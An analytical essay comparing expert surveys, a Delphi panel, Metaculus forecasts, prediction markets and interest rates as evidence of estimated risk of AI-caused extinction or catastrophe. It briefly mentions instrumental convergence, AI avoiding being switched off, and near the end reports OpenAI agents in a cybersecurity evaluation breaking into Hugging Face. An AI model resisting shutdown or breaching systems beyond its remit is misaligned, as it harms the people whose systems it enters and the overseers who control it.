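The UCL team gathered the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint website between January 2020 and February 2024. It emailed a random 99,516 of them and offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the final analysis are 4.3% of those invited, less than a third of ESPAI's rate. They are a broader group than ESPAI's conference authors, because they include scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

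Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 typed an answer to the question about their greatest worry. The team sorted these answers by hand into 51 categories and put some into two or three. The table shows the four most common categories and four that relate to extinction or loss of control.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
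| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

These figures show how extinction ranks among people's worries, not how likely they think it is, because the question makes them choose only one worry. Suppose all 3,718 researchers believed that AI had a 5% chance of ending humanity, but each worried more about the fake videos they saw every week. The UCL survey would have found that 0% worried most about extinction, while ESPAI would still have found a median of 5%. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand may name it as their greatest worry because nothing else would be as bad.

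Still, anyone who really thought AI had a one-in-twenty chance of wiping out or permanently disempowering humanity might be expected to worry about that more than about misinformation. One explanation for the mismatch is that people worry about what is close and familiar, whatever the odds. Another is that ESPAI's respondents were asked about extinction directly, while UCL's had to think of it themselves. Some of ESPAI's respondents may also have given 5% mostly out of habit. The UCL result is good evidence that extinction was not at the front of most researchers' minds in mid-2024, and it gives some reason to doubt how firmly they hold their probabilities.

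The 3.4% also leaves out people with closely related fears. A researcher who worried about "making increasingly high-stakes decisions using AI" without knowing its aims was counted under alignment and control, and one afraid of terrorists using AI to start a plague might be counted under malicious use. Because answers could fall into several categories, the share that mentioned existential risk, alignment and control, or disempowerment is between 4.0% and 8.4%. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, accepts in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" and that sorting by hand involved subjective judgment. She found about the same proportion in universities and in industry.

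O'Donovan's team criticises ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and argues that probability questions hide how varied and uncertain their opinions are. That is a fair complaint about a median quoted alone, but an open question about worries cannot replace a probability question, because it doesn't measure how likely people think any outcome is. The team also concludes that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of the same respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The survey did not define the term, so some respondents may have had something fairly modest in mind, but many evidently expected more than ordinary software.

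More than half of the researchers (54%) thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, while 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. Like the low ranking of extinction, this is consistent with the 5%, because a person can expect large benefits and still see a small chance of disaster. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey by Bao and others of 2,352 AI scientists, 41% of whom saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

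### A much lower bar for catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, did ask for probabilities and got some of the highest short-term figures in any poll of AI experts. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions in several rounds and sees everyone's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 panelists came from 37 countries. They answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

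The panel considered 24 kinds of risk. For each, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once for a "business as usual" world, in which governments and organisations add no further protections against AI, and once for a world that makes pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. These are the mean probabilities of catastrophic harm by 2030 for some of the risks:

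| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Even with pragmatic efforts, no risk's chance fell below 5%. LEAP's experts, by comparison, put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%.

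Most of the gap must come from the meaning of "catastrophic". For Saeri's panel, harm was catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition has a death threshold about 800 times higher and no financial alternative. At the 2025 rate, cybercrime losses reported by Americans would add up to $100 billion in about five years. If AI came to play a part in most online fraud, ordinary crime could pass the panel's threshold without killing anyone. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test, because some risks already did more damage than that every year.

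The thresholds also treat very different events as equally bad. A million deaths counts the same as $100 billion of damage, which works out at $100,000 a death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, and suggest that a lasting authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Two of the five risks that stayed above 10% even with pragmatic efforts were environmental harm and "inequality and unemployment". Few people who read that experts see a one-in-ten chance of an AI catastrophe would think of those.

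The definition may not explain the whole difference, though. LEAP's forecasts imply about a 16% chance that by 2031 AI will have caused at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The Delphi panel gave 21% to weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though it used the same financial threshold and a far higher one for deaths. The Delphi threshold includes intangible harms, and the panel's figure is a mean while LEAP's is a median, which matters because the panel disagreed sharply about the chance of the worst outcomes. But the panel's members were probably also more pessimistic than LEAP's.

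The way the researchers assembled the panel makes that likely. They defined an expert as someone with substantial knowledge or experience of "identifying, assessing, or addressing harms" from AI, so people who think AI does little harm were less likely to qualify. They invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of those took part. The other 109 panelists, 40% of the total, came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Panelists estimated only the risks on which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. Specialists in a risk may well understand it best, but they may also have chosen to work on it because they thought it serious. Saeri's team lists all this among the study's limitations, along with the panel's lack of a forecasting record.

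It is tempting to combine the 24 figures into one overall risk. If the risks were independent, with 18 at 10% or more and the other six at 5% or more, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%

But the categories overlap heavily. An AI that helped someone build a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and competition between companies is mainly a cause of other harms. If the catastrophes on the list would either all happen or all not happen, the overall chance would be only about 21.5%. The researchers did not ask for a combined probability, and they warn against inferring a high one.

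The figures are also conditional on one of two scenarios, and the panel did not necessarily expect the one with no further protections. The other scenario described "pragmatic" efforts so briefly that experts may have imagined quite different policies. Estimates for dangerous capabilities were about ten points lower with these efforts, which could mean that the panel thought these dangers easy to reduce, or only that high estimates have more room to fall.

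The same panel answered a question much like UCL's. Every member saw all 24 risks and chose the three that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 27%. Only 22% chose dangerous capabilities, which had the highest probability of catastrophe. If members had chosen at random, each risk would have averaged 12.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the panel's concerns but 20th in expected severity. The comparison is imperfect because only specialists estimated each probability. Still, the results show that specialists can give a risk a high probability while most of the panel is more concerned about other risks.

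### A poll of people who work on existential risk

The Summit on Existential Security is a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk. In February 2026 its organisers asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Fifty-nine people agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers were between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

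The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the median among ESPAI's respondents. The two questions are worded differently, but not enough to explain so large a difference in the answers. People mostly choose to work on existential risk because they think it is high, and the organisers then invited the most prominent of them. The organisers point out that this skews the sample.

Excluding people below a minimum level of worry would not be enough to produce the Summit's median of 25%. Removing everyone who answered below 5% from ESPAI's 2023 results for an "extremely bad" outcome would leave a median of at least 10% but under 25%. The Summit's guests therefore seem more worried than is typical even among researchers who take the danger seriously.

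The Summit's guests may still be right. Seismologists presumably also chose their field partly because they thought earthquakes important, and nobody dismisses their forecasts for that reason. But earthquakes happen often enough to check those forecasts, and nobody can yet check forecasts of extinction. It is therefore hard to tell whether the guests are worried because they understand the problem better or joined the field because they were already worried. Their 25% is a useful record of what the people who shape AI safety work believe, but it doesn't indicate what AI researchers in general think.

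The question never mentions AI, and the figure reflects other risks too. One respondent, who thought full extinction would be hard to bring about, had in mind things like a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. The figure is also not a figure for extinction. Another respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad. Others would not count a world in which humanity deliberately handed over to AI systems that shared its values. Guests who pictured the same future could therefore have given quite different answers.

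### Familiarity and concern

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for signs that specialists are more worried because they know the arguments. If so, other researchers should become more worried as they learn them. The survey measured agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. It did not ask for respondents' "P(doom)", which is slang for a person's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe.

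Field ran the project during a summer fellowship at Cambridge and published the results in January 2025. About 10% of the 1,090 people invited by email responded. Most of those invited had published at the NeurIPS conference, and the others were doctoral students, professional contacts and fellows from the Cambridge programme. Two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics and about a sixth worked in industry. Nine percent were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship.

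Among respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". These add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a researcher who puts the risk at 3% may think that people who put it at 50% overstate it and still want colleagues to work on it. Neither percentage can be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

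Respondents also rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. The abstract says that 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard the name. Another idea was scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The table gives the correlation between knowing each idea and agreeing with three of the statements. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

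| Familiarity with | "Catastrophic risks are overstated" | "We can always turn off our AIs" | "Researchers should be concerned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Scalable oversight | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.06 |
| Instrumental convergence | −0.23 | −0.30 | 0.09 |

People who knew the more specialised ideas were less likely to think the risks overstated or to trust an off switch. Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and low concern strong, but these correlations are small. A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and with a sample this size the true correlation could be from about −0.4 to almost zero. Familiarity made practically no difference to whether people thought researchers should be concerned at all.

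The ten or so safety researchers in the sample may account for much of the correlation between knowledge and concern. They knew the vocabulary best, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A group like that can create a correlation across the whole sample even if knowledge and concern are unrelated among everyone else. Calculating the correlation for academics alone would be a better test.

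Field suggests that skepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But people who find the idea of a rogue AI far-fetched have little reason to read about it, so the skepticism may come first. The same data could also be used to argue that worry comes from not knowing enough machine learning. Respondents who knew more about Markov random fields, a technical topic in machine learning, were more likely to agree that AGI is too far away to worry about, and this correlation (0.28) was slightly stronger than the one between knowledge of instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated.

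The survey included a small experiment in which each person read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention extinction. Those who read the warnings became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance, and only 87 people reached the questions that followed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration hardly changed their views after eight weeks. Lack of information probably explains some of the difference between specialists and other researchers, but there is little evidence that it explains most of it.

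Field also asked when people should build AGI, and 42% chose "eventually, but not soon" while 7% chose never. Such preferences depend on much more than the probability of disaster. A researcher who sees a 1% chance of extinction may still want to wait, while one who sees a 10% chance may want to go ahead because of the diseases AI could cure. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

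### What the polls can show about change

The table lists four of the polls in the order people answered them. Ordering them by publication date would put UCL's in a very different place.

| Answers collected | Poll | Result | Probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2024 | UCL | 3.4% worry most about existential risk | No |
| By January 2025 | Field | 77% say researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | No |
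| September–November 2025 | Saeri and colleagues | 21.5% mean for catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 | Yes, assuming no new protections |
| February 2026 | Summit | 25% median for extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | Yes, from any cause |

The 3.4%, 21.5% and 25% figures come from different people answering different questions, so the increase over less than two years is no evidence that anybody became more worried. The Delphi panel answered three times, but its members saw one another's answers between rounds, so any shift from September to November might reflect their colleagues' influence as much as events in AI.

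Each poll could serve as a baseline if someone repeated it. UCL's would detect the smallest change. With another 3,718 answers, a rise in the share classified as existential risk from 3.4% to about 4.3% would be too large to attribute to chance. However, a new team could produce the same rise just by classifying borderline answers as existential risk instead of alignment and control, so it would need to reclassify some of the 2024 answers alongside the new ones.

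A second Summit poll of the same size could detect a change in the mean only of about nine percentage points or more. The guest list would also change, so the organisers would need to compare the answers of people who came both times. In a repeat of the Delphi study, "business as usual" would mean something different, because governments and companies adopt new protections over time. Experts in 2028 would take for granted safeguards that did not exist in 2025, so their estimates might fall even if they had come to see AI itself as more dangerous.

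Without repeated polls, the closest evidence about change comes from comparing people within a single poll. In UCL's survey, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Summit guests who expected AGI sooner also tended to give higher risks. But people who already worry about AI may follow its progress more closely and expect AGI sooner as a result, so worry won't necessarily spread as more researchers come to expect AGI soon. Any increase in worry would also be small. If every UCL respondent had answered like those who thought AGI inevitable, about 95% would still have named some other worry. At the Summit, the correlation between a guest's expected date for AGI and their risk estimate was −0.25, so dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation, and with 59 people even that could be chance.

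## Metaculus and prediction markets, 2024 to 2026

Forecasting websites keep the same question open for years, so anyone can compare forecasts from different dates without recruiting another panel. On Metaculus, users post probabilities and can revise them at any time. The site combines these into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and scores users for accuracy once the outcome is known. On prediction markets, people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. A price of 14 cents for a share that would pay a dollar is read as a 14% probability.

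### The main Metaculus questions

The risk question with the most forecasters is *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, which a user called jzima posted in November 2017. In 2018, Tamay posted *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, which covers a fall of that size within any five-year period. Both questions cover all causes. Two questions from the summer of 2024 are more closely tied to AI. The user lbiii posted *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, which uses FRI's threshold for extinction, and will_aldred posted *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*

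| Question | Date | Forecasters | Community prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, any cause | March 2024 | – | 2% |
| | October 2025 | about 1,800 | 1% |
| | November 2025 | about 1,700 | 1% |
| Population falls by 10% or more, any cause | March 2024 | – | 36% |
| | October 2024 | 347 | 30% |
| | December 2024 | 368 | 35% |
| | August 2025 | 398 | 35% |
| | October 2025 | 413 | 33–35% |
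| | November 2025 | 413 | 35% |
| AI reduces humanity below 5,000 by 2100 | January 2025 | 44 | 1% |
| | October 2025 | 76 | 2% |
| Extinction within five years of AGI | October 2025 | 142 | 2% |

The fall from 2% to 1% on the extinction question is weak evidence that anyone became less worried. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post that discusses the ESPAI results published in January 2024, gives a figure of 0.3% for the same question, so the figure has varied almost sevenfold since then. The post also reports one forecaster's complaint that nobody has an incentive to do well on such questions or gets useful feedback on them. The forecaster thought that one of their own comments had arguably moved the community's estimates by about 10%.

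The figure for a 10% fall in population has been steadier. LEAP's experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), while Metaculus users put it at about 35%. The difference in wording cannot explain the gap. FRI counts deaths, whereas Metaculus counts the net change in population, which births would partly offset, so the Metaculus threshold should be harder to reach. Metaculus users seem to be more pessimistic, though they disagree widely. In August 2025 the middle half of their answers ran from 10% to 60%.

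In January 2025, the 44 forecasters on Metaculus's 5,000-survivor question had a median forecast of 1% but a mean of 19.1%. If the lower 22 forecasts were all 1%, the other 22 averaged about 37%, though this is approximate because Metaculus weights the forecasts. By late October the median had risen to 2%, but 32 more people had joined, which could explain the rise even if none of the original 44 had changed their forecasts. The XPT's superforecasters gave 0.38% for the same outcome, and its AI experts gave 3%.

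The figures in the table are also hard to reconcile. If humans have a 2% chance of being extinct five years after AGI arrives, and a 1% chance of being extinct by 2100, then AGI can be no more than 50% likely to arrive by 2095. Metaculus users expect it decades earlier. The question about extinction after AGI closes in 2036, so some people may have considered only an early and unusually dangerous AGI. But the simplest explanation is that 142 people answered one question and about 1,700 answered the other.

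Forecasters on Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) predict when the last human would die in that case. In early 2025, 66 forecasters gave a median date of March 2046. By November there were 71, and the median was July 2046, with a quarter of the probability before July 2033. The XPT's superforecasters, by contrast, placed less than a tenth of this century's AI extinction risk before 2050. Someone who held the Metaculus view should lower their estimate of the total risk as the years pass without a disaster, for example from 1% to about 0.75% if humanity reached mid-2033 with no other relevant news.

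### The Ragnarök questions

Tamay's question about a 10% fall in population belongs to a set called the Ragnarök series, after the doom of the gods in Norse myth. The series breaks the risk of near-extinction into links. Forecasters first say how likely the population is to fall by a tenth, then how likely AI is to be the cause if it does, and then how likely an AI catastrophe is to kill at least 95% of humanity. In October 2024 Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* page showed community predictions for all three, which multiply to

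0.30 × 0.37 × 0.68 ≈ 7.5%

That is several times the 1% or 2% that Metaculus gave for extinction from all causes. The two figures do not strictly contradict each other, because killing 95% of humanity would leave about 400 million people alive. In 2025, 44 forecasters on another Metaculus question gave a 22% chance that humanity would die out within 20 years of falling below 400 million. Multiplying by that 22% lowers the estimate to about 1.7%, in line with the direct question about extinction.

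However, the 22% covers population falls from any cause. Survivors of a pandemic might well recover, but survivors of an AI that deliberately killed 95% of humanity would presumably still have the AI to deal with. If the last link were 60% for AI, the chain would give 4.5%. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* found a wider gap, between the 12.16% chance of a 95% fall in population implied by the series and the 0.3% chance of extinction given by the direct question. For both to be right, humanity would have to have only about a 2.5% chance of dying out after losing 95% of its members.

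The chain also gives very different results at different dates:

| Link | Oct 2024 | Dec 2024 | March 2025 | Aug 2025 | Oct 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls by 10% or more | 30% | 35% | – | 35% | 33–35% |
| AI is the cause | 37% | – | 32% | 25% | 27% |
| AI catastrophe kills 95% or more | 68% | 45% | – | 22% | – |
| All three multiplied | 7.5% | – | – | 1.9% | – |

The implied risk fell by three-quarters in ten months, mostly because of the last link. The median forecast for that link had already dropped from 68% to 45% by the end of 2024, while the number of forecasters rose only from 226 to 241. Fifteen new forecasters would not normally move a median that far. But the Metaculus page for December shows that a quarter of the forecasts were at or below 13% and a quarter were at or above 86%. When opinion is this divided, there may be few forecasts in the middle, so a handful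 of new or revised ones can shift the median a long way. The extra weight on recent forecasts increases this effect. The drop is therefore not good evidence that a large group of forecasters became less worried.

The first two links are more stable. Together they give the probability of AI catastrophe, which was 11% in October 2024 and about 9% in both August and October 2025. LEAP's experts gave 5% in 2026, the top of the range estimated earlier from their forecasts for slow and rapid progress. The probability had been rising before 2024. A version of the Metaculus forecasts that gave more weight to users with good records went from 3.1% in June 2022 to 6.2% in September 2023. The two series can't be joined because they are weighted differently, but neither shows a rise after the end of 2023.

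Multiplying the medians of three different groups is also risky in itself, as it was with LEAP's scenarios.

### Manifold and the real-money exchanges

People on Manifold trade in a play currency called mana. The site's main market on the subject is whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. The probability stood at 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator* listing. That is about seven times the latest Metaculus figure for AI reducing humanity below 5,000 people.

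In the comments on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?*, one trader used Metaculus forecasts to defend a high price. The trader multiplied a 50% chance of weak AGI by the start of 2027, 48% for superintelligence within three years of it, 50% for a bad transition, 75% for an AI catastrophe killing at least 95% of people, and 40% for extinction after that. The result was a 3.6% chance of extinction this decade, while the direct Metaculus forecast for extinction by 2100 was 1.4% at the time. The trader acknowledged that the steps were correlated and told readers not to take the exact number seriously. The comparison still illustrates how far someone can move a forecast by choosing which questions to multiply.

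Prices in smaller markets are closer to private opinions. In March 2025 seven traders on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* gave a 5% chance of that happening over a period of three months or less. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, commented that in most such cases nobody would survive to settle the market, and that the price therefore covered only the narrower case in which an AI killed about half a billion people and Manifold kept working. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* offers eight conditional versions of the 5,000-survivor question, with prices from 4% to 66%, but it had two traders in May 2026.

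The Manifold market on whether the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome in the next ESPAI will exceed 5% should resolve fairly soon. Its price rose from 64% in March 2026, with 29 traders, to 69% in May, with 49. The market's creator has said that the 2024 wave will settle it. An automated trader repeatedly argued for "no" because answers tend to cluster at 5%, which seems a good argument. Respondents answered that survey in 2024, so the price cannot reflect any change in opinion since then.

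No major real-money exchange seems to offer a market on human extinction caused by AI. The Prindle Institute (2026), a centre for ethics, notes that the American exchange Kalshi has removed bets on people's deaths and the launch of nuclear weapons. It argues that exchanges should drop other markets on death and destruction too, because people who bet on them treat others' lives as a way to make money. Commercial incentives also discourage a market on AI extinction. The blog post *Mantic Monday* lists whether AI will be misaligned among the important questions that prediction markets neglect while they make their money from sports.

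### Why the price is a poor probability

If an exchange sold shares in human extinction by 2100, two traders would together put up a dollar to create one "yes" share and one "no" share, and the exchange would pay the dollar to whoever turned out to be right. The "yes" trader could never collect, because they would be dead if they were right. Someone who cared only about money would therefore pay nothing for a "yes" share, even if they thought extinction was 90% likely. The post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* concludes that traders have an incentive to bet on "no", because only that side can make a profit.

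But "no" is unattractive as well, because the money is tied up until 2100. At 4% annual interest, a dollar paid in 74 years is worth

1 / 1.04⁷⁴ ≈ $0.055

today. If the exchange pays no interest on deposits, a trader who is completely certain that humanity will survive should pay only about 5 cents for "no". The "yes" trader would have to put up the other 95 cents for a prize nobody could spend. Among people who care only about money, the trade would never happen, and there would be no price at all.

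Traders who think the risk is higher than Manifold's 14% gain nothing by buying "yes", and those who think it is lower can earn more from almost any other bet. A trader certain that the true figure is zero could buy "no" for 86 cents and receive a dollar in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* makes this complaint about Manifold and describes its doomsday prices as more like opinion polls. The 14% must therefore come from people who trade for other reasons, and it can be wrong in either direction for decades.

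The risk of extinction can also distort prices on quite different subjects. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* ("anthropic" here refers to the survival of observers, not to the company) gives a toy example. A share has a 50% chance of paying a dollar. If it doesn't pay, there is a two-thirds chance that the buyer gets nothing and a one-third chance that the buyer breaks even. The highest price p worth paying then satisfies

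p = 0.5 + 0.5 × ⅓ × p, so p = $0.60

If the break-even case represents extinction, when the lost stake would have been useless anyway, the 60-cent price is the event's probability given that humanity survives. Prices for events that require people to be alive in 2100 would then be slightly too high, by an amount that depends on the risk of extinction. In principle, someone could calculate that risk from the excess, but only if they already knew the event's true probability.

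### Replies to the incentive problem

Metaculus forecasters don't bet money, but many care about their reputation for good judgment. Some have joked about giving extinction the lowest possible probability, since they will get no score if everyone dies. This incentive is weak because almost no one forecasting today will be alive to enjoy a score in 2100, so even a slight wish to be honest should outweigh it. The lack of feedback is a bigger problem. A user can build an excellent record on elections and interest rates without ever learning whether their extinction forecasts are any good, and the XPT found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and estimates of long-term risk.

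Play money has a similar advantage, because mana is worth so little that traders can buy "yes" just to state a belief. A reader of Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* called the results "mana-weighted polls". The weighting has some justification, since people who have traded well on other subjects have more mana to spend. But a single rich enthusiast can count for more than dozens of ordinary traders, which matters when comparing the 14% with a survey median.

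Structuring a bet on doomsday as a loan avoids the problem of collecting, because the pessimist receives the money first. In a bet that the economist Bryan Caplan described on Econlib (2017), he paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humans are still living on the surface of the Earth on 1 January 2030. Assuming Yudkowsky valued a dollar in 2030 as much as a dollar in 2017, he would gain on average only if the chance of doomsday was above 50%.

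But the terms are also those of an ordinary loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, and Caplan wrote that he saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan. A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank would do better to borrow there, since a bank loan also goes unpaid if the world ends. Accepting Caplan's terms is therefore partly a public show of conviction. The lender also risks that a borrower who expects the world to end will have nothing left to repay the loan if it doesn't, and demanding collateral would defeat the purpose of the bet.

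*Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports that only one person besides Yudkowsky has accepted Caplan's offer. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 2030. Over less than four years, that implies interest of at least 19% a year. Colburn accepted a much more expensive loan than Yudkowsky did, which is stronger evidence of real alarm, but two people are too few to show what anyone else believes.

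Robin Hanson, an economist who helped develop the idea of prediction markets, has suggested selling tickets to shelters. The ticket price would rise if buyers grew more afraid of a disaster. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* accepts that this could partly solve the problem of collecting winnings after a disaster, since many disasters would leave survivors or take time to kill everyone. But it argues that rational traders who bet on a disaster would lose money until it happened. Over decades, they would grow poorer and have less influence on the price, whether or not they were right about the odds.

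The creator of Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe was the correct* promises to poll experts in 2100, possibly including superintelligences, on what probability people should have given in 2023 to AI causing extinction or a worse fate by 2075. In September 2025 the price was 38%, with 17 traders. Traders on either side can collect if humanity survives, but their money is tied up for three-quarters of a century. The experts would also know that humanity had survived, and might conclude that the danger had never been so great, even if survival had been mostly luck.

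The more practical remedy is to bet on something that will be settled soon. McDuck proposes markets on smaller AI disasters, because plagues, wars and financial crashes tend to follow a power law, in which the chance of a disaster falls in a regular way as its size increases. Traders could price the smaller disasters and someone could then extend the curve. The trouble is how far it has to go. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 1,000 people. An AI catastrophe would be about 800,000 times larger. If the probability falls with the square root of the size, the chance of catastrophe is

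50% / 800,000^0.5 ≈ 0.06%

With an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the estimate is 0.85%, fifteen times as high. A few years of data on small accidents would not be enough to tell reliably which exponent is right. The curve for accidents also might not apply to an AI that set out to kill everyone.

Other proxies are easier to settle but less directly related to AI catastrophe. Kendiukhov's list includes a market on whether Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. Polymarket, a real-money exchange, had a market on whether Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of October 2026, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the price on 10 October. Traders had an incentive to be accurate, but a company might pause for reasons other than fear of catastrophe, such as public pressure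 or a government order.

### What interest rates might reveal

Government bonds trade on a far larger scale than anything on a prediction market, and some economists think bond prices already contain a forecast about AI. In *AGI and the EMH* (January 2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that investors who expected transformative AI would push up long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. The efficient-market hypothesis (EMH) holds that prices already reflect what investors know.

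The argument works for both good and bad outcomes. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, and so do people who expect to be far richer, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. In both cases borrowers must offer more interest to attract money. But real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

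A standard approximation in economics gives an idea of how strong the signal would be:

r ≈ ρ + θg + λ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and λ is the chance each year that everyone dies. A 5% risk of extinction spread evenly over 74 years makes λ about 0.07% a year, which would raise interest rates by only 0.07 percentage points. Guests at the Summit on Existential Security gave a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment. Even if all of that risk were extinction, it would add about 0.4 points. Ordinary economic news can easily hide changes of that size.

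Investors would have to fear a much greater risk for the effect on real interest rates to be obvious. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add almost seven percentage points. Low real rates are therefore good evidence that most investors did not expect imminent extinction, but they are compatible with the risk estimates of ESPAI's respondents, the XPT's experts and LEAP. Rates are more informative about expected growth. If θ were 1, expected consumption growth of 15% a year would by itself add 15 points. A sharp rise in rates would therefore not show that investors feared catastrophe, since they might equally expect to become much richer.

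Critics doubt that interest rates reveal even this much. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* argues that nobody can get rich by betting on an early arrival of transformative AI, because the bet ties up an investor's money until the investor is either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. It makes more sense for the investor to spend more now, but no single person can spend enough to move the world's interest rates. In stock markets, by contrast, a few well-informed traders can correct a price because they can make a fortune doing it. A comment on *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original argument, adds that no analyst will be paid to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%.

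Defenders reply that people who expect transformative AI soon can trade on that belief. In the discussion of *AGI and the EMH*, one reader pointed out that they can borrow at today's low rates, which follows the same logic as Yudkowsky's deal with Caplan. But banks limit how much they lend to people who plan to spend it all, so a small number of convinced borrowers would probably have little effect. Interest rates would then reflect the beliefs of ordinary savers, most of whom have never thought about the subject. This makes rates better evidence of what ordinary investors expect than of what will happen.

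### The break-in of July 2026 and Coxon's resignation

One might have expected two events in 2026 to move all these figures. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026) reports that on 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later, Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

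No published figures show the same group's forecast shortly before and after either event. The nearest readings are these:

| Date | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Metaculus users | 1% for extinction by 2100, any cause |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP experts | AI catastrophe: 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| June 2026 | Manifold traders | 14% for AI wiping out humanity by 2100 |
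| 10 September 2026 | Four AI models (AIRO) | AI catastrophe: 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
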